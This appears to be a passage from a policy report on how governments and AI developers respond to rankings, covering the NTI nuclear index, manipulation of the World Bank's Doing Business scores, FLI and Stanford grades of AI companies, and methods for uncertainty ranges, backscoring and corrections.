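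The effort included a series of Nuclear Security Summits, at which governments announced what they would do. NTI published its early editions shortly before the summits, so their effects up to 2016 are almost impossible to separate. The summits ended that year, but the index continued. If the index had been the main cause, countries should have kept leaving the ranking, but the number of ranked countries has stayed at 22 since 2018. By 2023, eight of the 22 had enlarged their stocks of weapons-usable nuclear material.

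This comparison is not decisive, because the countries that were easiest to persuade had probably given up their material already, and nine of the 22 have nuclear weapons that they do not intend to give up. But the other 13 have no nuclear weapons, and they have kept their material too. The summits and the American programme behind them therefore seem to have had more influence than the index. The index may have helped by giving officials and campaigners a public list of which countries still held what material.

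The ranking itself also gave governments little reason to remove material. A country that does so leaves the main table instead of climbing it, and joins the much larger group that NTI ranks on fewer categories.

### Reforms aimed at a ranking

The evidence is much better for the World Bank's Doing Business report, which scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a firm could meet official requirements, such as registering a company or getting a building permit. The Bank began publishing the data in the early 2000s and, from 2006, ranked every country it covered.

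Many governments said openly that they were trying to climb the Doing Business ranking. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that Indonesia aimed for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20. Rwanda cited one of the indicators in its national strategy for reducing poverty. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examines English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials of 26 countries about the ranking. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to a particular rank.

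India went further than most countries. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to raise the country from about 130th place to 50th, and later to 30th. Within about a month of the announcement, a government department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's questions almost exactly. India cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one, and the central government began ranking states on its own 98-point plan. Officials also lobbied the Bank for better scores. In 2017 India rose 30 places and entered the top 100 for the first time.

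India's governments treated the two rankings very differently. Part of the reason may be that different parties were in power in 2012 and 2014, but Modi's government had not created an independent nuclear regulator by 2016 either. More likely, the responses differed because the rankings had different audiences. Modi believed that investors and voters paid attention to Doing Business, while a government could expect no comparable reward for improving its nuclear security score.

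Reforms made to improve a ranking can still be useful, since someone who can register a company in one day instead of 27 benefits. But the ranking mostly measured rules on paper. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, whose work Doshi and colleagues cite, compared those rules with what firms reported in surveys and found large differences. Firms in some countries that ranked poorly for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries that ranked better. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by rewriting a rule that officials did not follow. An Indonesian minister said that his ministry had issued a regulation in response to the Bank's survey.

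Modi's opponent Rahul Gandhi proposed checking India's Doing Business score by asking Indians whether business had become easier for them. The nuclear index also scores rules, so states can likewise comply with little effort. As Chari pointed out, a state can set up a regulator on paper without giving it the power to correct anything. But NTI cannot run a check like Gandhi's, because it cannot survey the guards at nuclear sites.

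### How much rankings change policy

Public statements show that governments wanted better ranks, but they may have been planning the same reforms anyway. Doshi and colleagues tested this in several ways, starting with the 51 countries that had set up committees to plan reforms using the Doing Business data.

| 2007–2014 | Countries with a committee | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms a year | 2.7 | 1.2 |
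| Change in rank over the period | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Countries with committees carried out more reforms, and each reform raised their rank by nearly twice as much as it did elsewhere (last row). Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the committees chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. That is plausible, but the committees may also have produced larger and better reforms. Nobody recorded when each committee began, only that it existed by 2015, so some governments may have set one up after their reforms had started to succeed.

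Doshi and colleagues next compared four measures of how hard it was to start a business in 134 countries before and after the Bank began to rank every country in 2006. All four were already falling, so the researchers allowed for the general trend and each country's level in the previous year. After 2006, the cost of starting a business was about 5% lower than expected from these factors, and the number of procedures was about 2% lower. The number of days and the minimum capital that founders needed showed no clear break.

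These effects are small, and the two positive results are only borderline statistically significant. The Bank had been publishing country data since 2002 and had listed the best and worst performers in 2005, so some governments may have reacted before 2006, which would make an effect harder to detect.

Doshi and colleagues avoided the problem of timing by running an experiment. They asked 150 American investment professionals to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income, taken from India. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank.

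Investors who saw the rank of 30 gave answers 1.1 points higher on average than those who saw 130, but only 0.15 points higher than those who saw no rank, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the effect therefore came from the bad rank, which lowered answers by about one point. The experiment probably overstates the effect in practice, because real investors know far more than four facts about a country. It also measured what people said they would recommend, not where they put their money.

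Governments responded similarly to bad ratings of their work against human trafficking. The US State Department has published these ratings in an annual report since 2001, sorting countries into a few broad tiers. Between 2000 and 2011, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely as a country outside it to make all forms of trafficking a crime in a given year. This comparison adjusts for civil liberties, neighbouring countries' laws and other conditions. Countries in the lowest tier were seven to eight times as likely as countries outside the report to pass such a law, and those in the top tier about three times as likely.

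The State Department had more influence than a private scorer, because a country with a bad rating could in principle lose American aid, though this rarely happened. Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. So rankings can change the laws governments pass, particularly when a government does badly and someone it cares about is watching. There is much less evidence on whether life or safety improves afterwards.

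### Manipulation of nuclear and health scores

Very little is on record about manipulation of the nuclear and health indices. A few governments sent Economist Impact contradictory replies, and the scores countries gave themselves for the WHO differ from those outside experts gave them. Both may have innocent explanations, and neither is a documented case of a government falsifying evidence to raise its score.

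The lack of cases is only weak evidence that governments answer honestly, because no one audits their replies. The two NTI indices also differ in how a government could lie. For the GHS Index, it would have to publish a false document that its own citizens could read, while for the nuclear index an official can describe a classified rule that outsiders cannot check.

### How the World Bank altered its own ranking

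The best-documented manipulation of a country index happened inside the World Bank, which published the Doing Business index. China ranked 78th in the 2017 report, and Chinese officials complained repeatedly that year that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what followed. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for the investigation.

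By October 2017 the new report was ready for the printer, with China in 85th place. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's rank with data from Hong Kong added, which would have lifted it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. The team also considered scoring each country on the better of its two surveyed cities instead of an average, but dropped the idea because it would have raised China's competitors as well.

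A small group then looked for individual answers that it could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. It found three, on starting a business, legal rights for lenders and borrowers, and paying taxes. On legal rights, for example, experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law, so the group gave China more credit for it. The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

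The group could favour China by changing a judgement about that country, where a different answer looked defensible, but not by changing a general rule, which applied to every country. Scores were also so close together that less than a point could move a country seven places. The same conditions exist in any index that relies on expert judgement and publishes exact ranks.

Machen and colleagues found similar changes in the 2020 report. Jordan ranked first and Saudi Arabia second in the draft list of countries that had improved most. Staff raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan. Saudi Arabia was a major customer of the Bank's paid advisory services, some of which dealt with improving the conditions that Doing Business measured.

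Azerbaijan's score, by contrast, was lowered. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was by then directing it, suspected that the government had improperly influenced the private experts who supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but Djankov still had it leave out three of them, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points. His suspicion is the closest the case comes to manipulation by a government, and the team's check gave it little support. Machen and colleagues also warn against reading their findings as evidence of misconduct by Chinese or any other government officials, who had a legitimate interest in their countries' ranks.

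The people involved dispute parts of this account. Djankov denied having a role in revising the 2018 report, though the investigators found emails and building records that contradicted him. Kim said his staff might have misunderstood his wish to be kept informed. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*.

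Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the World Bank then paused the next report and began a series of reviews. Many staff had kept silent until then because they feared for their jobs. Short-term consultants were especially vulnerable because some needed their contracts to stay in the United States. The Bank's board authorised the release of the investigation on 16 September 2021 (*Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, World Bank, 2021). The Bank ended Doing Business that month, after 18 years.

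### Safeguards and the successor

Several of the faults were ordinary gaps in procedure. For instance, staff believed that no one should announce a new method and apply it in the same edition, but this was only a custom, so Djankov could ignore it. The table adapts the investigators' findings and recommendations to a scorecard of AI developers.

| What went wrong at the World Bank | Safeguard for a scorecard |
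|---|---|
| Senior managers saw draft ranks and asked for better ones | Only the research team sees grades before they are final |
| Staff changed data after approving the report for printing | Freeze the data, and log every later change with its reason and the person who approved it |
| A manager applied a new method weeks before publication | Announce a new method in one edition and use it in the next |
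| Staff had no safe way to object | Name someone outside the organisation who can receive complaints |
| The Bank sold advice to countries it ranked | Take no money from the companies graded, or from anyone with a large stake in them |

Business Ready (B-READY), the World Bank's replacement for Doing Business, has data safeguards and clear approval protocols, according to the Bank's *General Methodology*. It also combines surveys of firms with answers from experts to cover practice as well as rules, which should make reforms that exist only on paper less rewarding. Norman Loayza, who directs the project, said before its launch that the new system would prevent a repeat of the scandal, according to Devex's *World Bank's scandal-hit 'Doing Business' seeks redemption with revamp*.

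Loayza also promised to publish the raw data, the scores, the calculations and the tools needed to repeat them, according to Reuters' *World Bank set to launch more robust, transparent business climate rankings* (2023). fDi Intelligence reports 1,200 published indicators for each economy. This openness would help outsiders find errors and odd judgements, but it might not have exposed the changes to China's score, because anyone who repeated the calculation with the altered data would also have got 78th place. To detect such changes, outsiders also need the frozen draft or the log of changes.

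In 2023 the Bank's officials were still debating whether B-READY should rank countries. Ranks had given the Bank's leaders a reason to interfere, but they had also made the old report influential. In a 2005 paper, Bank staff praised the use of a single rank because politicians and journalists understood it easily, and compared it to keeping score in sport. A scorer who publishes broad bands instead of exact ranks gives up some of that influence. In return, small changes to the data matter less, except for countries close to the edge of a band.

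Some critics think the reforms missed the main problem. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready project* (2024) reports that groups monitoring the Bank call B-READY "label washing" because they think it still puts the private sector first. Their objection is to what the index rewards rather than how accurately the Bank scores countries, so better data protection cannot address it.

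## How AI developers have responded to being graded

AI developers have been graded for only a few years, but they have already reacted much as governments did. Several have answered questionnaires and published documents when scorers asked. They have been much less willing to accept limits on what they build or release.

### Grades from December 2025 to July 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded eight companies in December 2025. In July 2026, FLI graded the same eight plus Mistral.

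| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Place | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 1st, then 1st | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2nd, then 2nd | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 3rd, then 3rd | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 6th, then 4th | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | 5th, then 5th | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | 8th, then 6th | Neither time |
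| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 4th, then 7th | December only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | 7th, then 8th | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | 9th | No |

Only Meta's score rose. Alibaba Cloud's score fell, but the company moved up two places because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell further. In December, only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth, so the order of those five companies meant little. OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, which put it below the cutoff for a C+.

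Part of the general decline may come from changes in the grading. Two of the eight reviewers left after December and one joined, and FLI added indicators on serious incidents and military use. The six indicators for risk assessment stayed the same, but OpenAI's grade in that domain fell from a B to a C+. FLI now considered OpenAI the leader there and praised its outside testing. Either the panel had become stricter or it expected more of companies whose models had become more capable.

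xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and FLI gives no reason for its silence. The survey indicator itself is worth too little to explain a fall of 0.52 points. But the survey also asks about whistleblowing and safety teams, and xAI's grade for governance fell from a D to an F. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which could mean that it has none or that nobody told them about it. DeepSeek answered neither survey and lost even more points than xAI, so a company's score can fall sharply without any change in its cooperation.

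Meta's rise has several possible causes. In December FLI had urged it to answer the survey, join voluntary international schemes, sign the EU's code of practice and give more detail about its models. By July Meta had answered the survey, reported more tests and published a fuller safety framework, but it had not signed the code or sent a report to the G7's scheme. Reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle, and that change may explain more of the rise than FLI's advice does.

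FLI's more demanding advice had less effect. In both editions, published seven months apart, it recommended that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set measurable thresholds, which would let outsiders check when a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, sees more influence than this. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies had initially shown little or no interest in it. Participation has grown since the early editions, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both earned praise in December for filling in the survey. But the number of companies that replied did not change between December, when it was five of eight, and July, when it was five of nine.

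### Mistral's reply

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source companies. Its models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Mistral argued that this lets businesses build in the safety controls they need, and that it is riskier for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection has some merit. One of FLI's indicators is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (training it further), which is hardly possible once the company has released the model's weights. But that is only one of 37 indicators, and open weights do not prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework, which it promised to do when it signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

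Axios raises the separate concern that FLI has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. A less worried panel might well give higher grades, but it would not necessarily rank the companies differently, because it would be reading the same evidence.

### Gains and losses in the Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a better test of whether companies respond to scorers. Foundation models are large models on which other products are built. In the first edition, in October 2023, researchers scored ten companies on information they had already made public. Scores ranged from 12 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In May 2024 the team scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, but this time it asked each company to submit a report, according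 to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

The average score rose from 37 to 58. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The index very probably caused much of this disclosure, because the information first appeared in reports the companies wrote for it. Some of the new answers were simple clarifications, such as that a company had not used human labour to create training data. Others were more substantial, such as how much computing power a company had used to train its main model.

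The gains did not last. The average in the third edition, from December 2025, was 40.7. The table shows the six companies scored in every edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| **Average of these six** | **36** | **54** | **43** |
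| **Average of all companies scored** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) announced the third edition. Its title is correct, but the overall averages exaggerate the decline. The overall average fell 17 points from the second edition, while the average for the six companies scored in all three editions fell 11. Newcomers with low scores, such as xAI and Midjourney with 14 each, account for part of the difference. The six companies' average is still 7 points higher than in 2023, mostly because AI21 Labs and Amazon improved a lot. Anthropic and Google are also above their first scores, but OpenAI and Meta are well below theirs.

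Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also added indicators and "raise[d] the bar" for several others. For example, a company could once earn points by describing several risks of its model, but now has to set out systematically which risks it considered during development. A lower score therefore does not always mean that a company disclosed less.

Some developers did disclose less in 2025. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, more than two-thirds of its score, which weakens its argument that outsiders can scrutinise its models. Without 2025 scores on the old questions, nobody can say how much of the total decline in scores reflects reduced disclosure rather than changes to the questions.

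Cooperation with the researchers also fell. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition sent a report, but six of the 13 in the 2025 edition did not, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, so the team had to gather the information itself. The seven companies that sent reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. But Anthropic, which sent no report, scored 46, higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all sent one.

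Those five companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all ranked near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. This fits the experiment on the Doing Business ranking, in which a bad rank deterred investors much more than a good one attracted them. The top three companies, led by IBM with 95 points, all sell mainly to businesses, which may care more about such details than consumers do.

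### Fuller frameworks with weaker promises

Four developers have weakened earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. The table compares the changes, as the Future of Life Institute describes them, with each company's grade for its safety framework.

| Company | Earlier promise | Current position | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay release whenever its safety procedures cannot keep up | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead | C+ | B− |
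| OpenAI | Release only models with medium risk or less after safeguards | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but possibly relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | No commitment to pause | C+ | C |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level and withhold release at the "high" level | Continue in both cases, with mitigations | D+ | C− |

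Two of the four grades went up, but the increases may be tiny, because Anthropic's December average was 2.65 and Meta's was 1.62, both just short of the next grade. FLI published these unrounded domain scores in December but only letter grades in July, so readers cannot tell how far the averages moved.

The reviewers had noticed the weaker promises. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and FLI recommended that the company reverse it. But the reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for additions to its framework, including regular risk reports and a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company has followed its own procedures.

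None of the four indicators for safety frameworks measures whether a company has kept its earlier promises. FLI described the changes under existential safety instead, but no company's letter grade fell in that category either. Anthropic and OpenAI rose from a D to a D+, Google DeepMind stayed at a D, and Meta stayed at an F.

A simple checklist would have the same weakness. Suppose it has 20 items of equal weight and a company meets ten of them, one of which is a promise to pause. If the company then drops the promise but meets four more items, such as publishing risk reports, its score rises from 50% to 65%, even if the promise was the only item that could have stopped a dangerous release.

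A scorer can also credit a company for adding to its safety policy and miss what the company removed. In December the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised Google DeepMind for extending its framework to harmful manipulation and misalignment, but according to FLI's later account, that version no longer contained any commitment to pause. OpenAI's current wording dates from April 2025, so two of the four companies had retreated before FLI published its December grades.

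Anthropic defends its change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures by only one company could be counterproductive because less careful rivals may take the lead if a careful company stops. FLI's reviewers reply that if every company makes its caution depend on the others, none has to act first. The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on how close its rivals are and how much less careful they would be, neither of which FLI measures.

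A scorer can record a withdrawn promise without settling that dispute. The company should lose only the credit it earned for the promise. With an extra penalty, a company that never promised anything could outscore one that withdrew a promise, which would discourage companies from making promises.

### Raising a grade without becoming safer

The table lists five ways a developer could gain credit without reducing any danger. "Observed" means a company has done it, whether or not it did so to raise its grade.

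| Method | Observed or only possible | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a longer framework while weakening its promises | Observed at Anthropic and Meta | Compare each version with the last and withdraw credit for whatever the company has dropped |
| Sign a pledge without carrying it out | Observed at Z.ai and Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but have published no framework | Give credit for the promised action, not the signature |
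| Disclose something once and then stop | Observed at AI21 Labs | List lapsed disclosures and withdraw the credit |
| Choose friendly evaluators | Payment and limits on publication observed; softened findings only possible | Have an independent body choose and pay the testers |
| Tune a model to public benchmarks | Only possible, since no reviewer has named a company | Keep some questions secret and replace them for each edition |

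Signing safety commitments has done little so far to raise companies' grades. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code and came last, while Meta refused to sign the code and came fourth. Of the nine companies' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement on superintelligence, yet Z.ai's grade for information sharing fell from a C− to a D. FLI's reviewers choose their own weights, so they can largely ignore an empty pledge that a fixed formula would have to count.

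Outside testing is harder to judge. By December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had acknowledged restrictions on what their testers could publish before a release. In July reviewers criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying their testers. Payment alone is not suspicious, because skilled testing takes time. But if developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the testers, testers could write a harsh report without risking their next contract.

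Four of FLI's nine indicators for current harms are public benchmarks. One reviewer warned in December that such tests are narrow and sometimes gamed. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, so outsiders cannot easily check for gaming.

Secret questions would help. Suppose one model scores 95 on the public questions and 80 on secret ones of equal difficulty, while another scores 88 and 87. The secret questions reverse the ranking, and the first model's 15-point drop suggests that it had learned the public questions rather than the behaviour they are meant to measure.

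### First place as a certificate

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the company's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

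One of the signatories was Max Tegmark, whose institute, FLI, had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies four months earlier. The two judgements are compatible, because the ranking only compared Anthropic with the other companies. Its overall grade was a C+, and it got a D+ for existential safety, the domain closest to the statement's complaint. Several of FLI's reviewers had made the same complaint in July, when they described both Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

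It is therefore a mistake to read first place as a safety certificate. The statement could also lead readers to the opposite mistake of inferring that the companies it does not name are safer. FLI graded none of them higher for existential safety. OpenAI also got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six failed.

Investors and customers are the most likely to misread a ranking, because they may hear a company's rank without its grade. A scorer could reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard and listing the companies that meet it beside the ranking. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that even the strongest performers were far from meeting adequate safety expectations, so no company would have been on that list.

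## Publishing, correcting and revising the scores

A scorer can publish a list of companies that meet a minimum standard, a rank, a number, a letter grade or a list of actions still to take, or can give no overall result. Readers can draw different conclusions from each, even when the evidence is the same. After publication, the scorer has to fix mistakes, revise questions and decide what to do when events make the grades out of date.

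### Ranks, scores, grades and lists of actions

In 2026 NTI gave every country a score, a rank and a number of "actions remaining". The table, from NTI's *Findings*, shows six of the 22 countries in the theft ranking.

| Country | Score | Rank | Actions remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 92 | 1st | 5 |
| Canada | 91 | joint 2nd | 4 |
| Switzerland | 91 | joint 2nd | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 82 | 6th | 3 |
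| United States | 66 | 14th | 6 |
| China | 65 | 15th | 5 |

Across all 22 countries, those with higher scores tend to have fewer actions left (the correlation is −0.78). Yet the United Kingdom, ranked sixth, has the fewest left, and China has as many left as Australia, which ranks 14 places higher. The count also gives every action equal weight. A government can order yearly cybersecurity tests by changing a regulation, while disposing of tonnes of plutonium can take decades.

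A list of actions is useful because officials can work through it. On the index's home page, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) invites visitors to "see what my government can do". News outlets may still prefer to report the rank. Eight days after the 2026 edition came out, the Emirati newspaper The National ran the headline *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026). NTI also mentions military attacks on the country's Barakah nuclear power plant. The rank can be accurate despite the attacks, because security rules cannot stop an army, but a reader who sees only the rank will not learn about them.

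Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. In the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July 2026 scores, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) are one place apart. So are Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32), although the gap between their scores is 69 times as large.

Letter grades remove the false difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both get a D−, but they create new false differences at the grade boundaries. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, 0.02 short of a C+. Google DeepMind's 2.01 is also a C, 0.01 above the cutoff, and it could have been a C− if one or two reviewers had marked the company a step lower in one domain.

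For the 2014 edition of the NTI Nuclear Security Index, Economist Impact sorted countries' nuclear stocks into eight bands because the exact amounts were uncertain (NTI, 2014). But it then used these bands to calculate scores and ranks, and a difference of one point could change a country's rank.

NTI does not rank countries in its assessment of radioactive sources. From the first assessment, in the 2020 edition, NTI (2021) let readers download all the data instead. In 2026 it reported that 54 of 176 countries and areas had no security requirements for such sources and that 90 kept no national registry. These counts are easy to understand and do not depend on weights, but they may put less pressure on governments because no country comes last. Only three countries have improved their security requirements since 2023, but this is weak evidence against the format because progress also stalled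 on several questions that do count towards a rank.

FLI could combine these formats. It already makes recommendations to each company. For example, it recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. FLI could list each company's recommendations beside its grade, then mark each one as done, partly done or not done in the next edition. It could also put companies in the same group when the difference between their scores is too small to trust.

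### Calculating an uncertainty range

FLI could use its reviewers' separate grades, which it keeps confidential, to decide which score differences are too small to trust. The table shows how this would work for two invented companies. Each figure is one reviewer's average grade across the six domains.

| Reviewer | Company X | Company Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 | +0.10 |
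| 2 | 1.10 | 1.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **+0.01** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.46** | **0.45** | **0.10** |

The standard deviation measures how widely the reviewers' figures spread around their average. With five reviewers, the usual 95% range is:

average ± 2.78 × standard deviation ÷ √5

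Company X's range is 0.31 to 1.45, and company Y's is almost the same. These ranges are wide mainly because reviewer 1 is generous and reviewer 5 is strict, which affects both companies equally. The scorer should therefore compare the companies using the last column, where the range for the difference is −0.12 to +0.14. This range includes zero, so the scorer should report a tie. If the reviewers disagreed by the same amount, a gap of 0.22, like the one between Alibaba Cloud and xAI, would be large enough to support a ranking.

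FLI's real calculation would be slightly harder because not every reviewer grades every domain. FLI could draw seven names at random from its seven reviewers, allowing repeats, and recalculate every company's score from that panel. After several thousand draws, it could publish how often each company finished in each place in the ranking, without revealing any reviewer's grades.

Other indices already check how reliable their scores are. The Corruption Perceptions Index averages at least three sources for each country, and the *Short Methodology Note* explains that Transparency International publishes a confidence interval based on how much those sources differ. Jiang, who manages the World Bank's governance indicators, reports that reasonable changes to the sources, weights and treatment of missing data left the estimates largely unchanged.

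A range based on reviewers' grades reflects only how much the reviewers disagree. FLI's reviewers all read the same evidence, so they could all agree on a grade that was too high if a company had hidden a serious failure.

### Recalculating old scores

When a scorer changes the questions, old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Backscoring solves this by recalculating the earlier scores under the new rules. For the 2014 nuclear index, NTI added eight subindicators, revised others and adjusted the weights. Researchers answered the new questions as of 2011, when they had collected the evidence for the first edition. If a regulation dated from 2007, for example, the country got credit for it in the recalculated 2012 score. Where the date was unclear, they asked the government or made an assumption.

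The next table compares the original 2012 scores, from Physics Today's *Scorecard shows wide disparity in the security of world’s weapons materials*, with the recalculated ones.

| Country | 2012, as published | 2012, recalculated | 2014 | Apparent change | Change under the same rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 52 | 63 | 64 | +12 | +1 |
| Japan | 68 | 70 | 76 | +8 | +6 |
| Pakistan | 41 | 43 | 46 | +5 | +3 |
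| Iran | 46 | 39 | 39 | −7 | 0 |
| India | 49 | 40 | 41 | −8 | +1 |

India and China each gained one point, although a reader who compared the published figures would think that India's security had got much worse and China's much better. India's recalculated score was probably lower partly because the new edition included more questions about insider threats, a weak area for India.

Published ranks are just as misleading. India rose from 28th in 2012 to 23rd in 2014 because seven countries left the ranking, six of which had been above it. Under the 2014 rules, India was 23rd of the remaining 25 countries in both years.

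The 2026 edition has the same problem. Italy scored 77 in the 2023 report and 79 in the 2026 report, but NTI lists its score as unchanged because the recalculated 2023 score is also 79.

FLI compares its new grades with the original grades from the previous edition, even though it added two indicators in July 2026. It cannot recalculate the old grades with a formula, because its reviewers choose their own weights. But it could ask the current panel to grade the previous evidence for two or three companies under the new rules. If those grades were lower than the originals, it would probably be because the panel had become stricter or the new indicators had made the test harder.

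### The United States' ten-point fall

The United States' score fell by 10 points to 66 in 2026, the largest drop NTI has recorded for any country between editions. NTI had revised the framework again, for example by rewriting its cybersecurity questions and adding questions about protecting nuclear sites in wartime. But it also recalculated the 2023 score under the revised framework, getting 76, so the new questions alone cannot explain the fall.

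According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the main cause was that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, had lost some of its independence. NTI blames three executive orders from 2025, which it says also undermined accepted principles of security culture. It adds that the United States has suspended international cooperation on nuclear security.

E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that the investors and allies of President Trump who supported the changes at the NRC wanted faster permits for new nuclear technology. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy and argued that rising demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly. Faster licensing does not in itself make a regulator less independent. The NRC's independence depends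 more on whether it can still refuse a licence that the White House wants it to grant.

The size of the United States' ten-point fall also depends on how NTI scores the regulator's independence. Under the 2023 weights, a yes-or-no question about an independent regulator was worth 7.8 points. If the 2026 weights are similar and the United States lost those points, one answer accounts for most of the fall. A partial loss of independence would then lower the score as much as abolishing the regulator. NTI could publish how many points each cause contributed.

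### How the health index changed after COVID-19

The first GHS Index, in 2019, had 140 questions. NTI revised the framework in 2020 and 2021 using lessons from the pandemic, raising the total to 171 and giving more attention to political leadership, communication and public trust. NTI also replaced the experts' weights with equal ones. The 2026 Africa Health Security Index has 190 questions, including new ones on climate, on developing and delivering medicines and vaccines, and one on the share of health facilities that have no electricity. Evidence is mixed on whether the old scores predicted deaths, so these additions may make the index more complete without improving its predictions.

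The Africa index also shows how backscoring can go wrong. African experts reviewed the framework in May 2025, and NTI made 12 of the resulting changes after research had started. It did not have the resources to research all the old answers again, so for four of the questions the team assumed that a country without a capacity in 2026 had also lacked it in 2019 and 2021.

This shortcut can hide a decline. Suppose a country had a unit coordinating work on animal diseases in 2021 and closed it in 2024. The researchers would record that the country had never had one, and its score on that question would stay at zero instead of falling. The shortcut would be worse for scoring AI developers, because several have withdrawn promises or stopped publishing information. A scorer should therefore save a dated copy of every document it uses, so that it can answer questions added later for earlier years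 too.

### Corrections

In its first edition, published on 11 January 2012, NTI scored Norway's stock of nuclear material incorrectly and gave the country 81 points and ninth place. Norway should have had 82 points and tied with Poland for eighth. After the correction, Ukraine dropped from 13th to 14th for quantities and sites, though nothing about Ukraine had changed.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative handled this well. It placed a notice at the front of the corrected report with the old and new figures, mentioned the effect on Ukraine, and apologised. It mainly left out the date of the correction, which would have helped anyone who had already quoted the first version.

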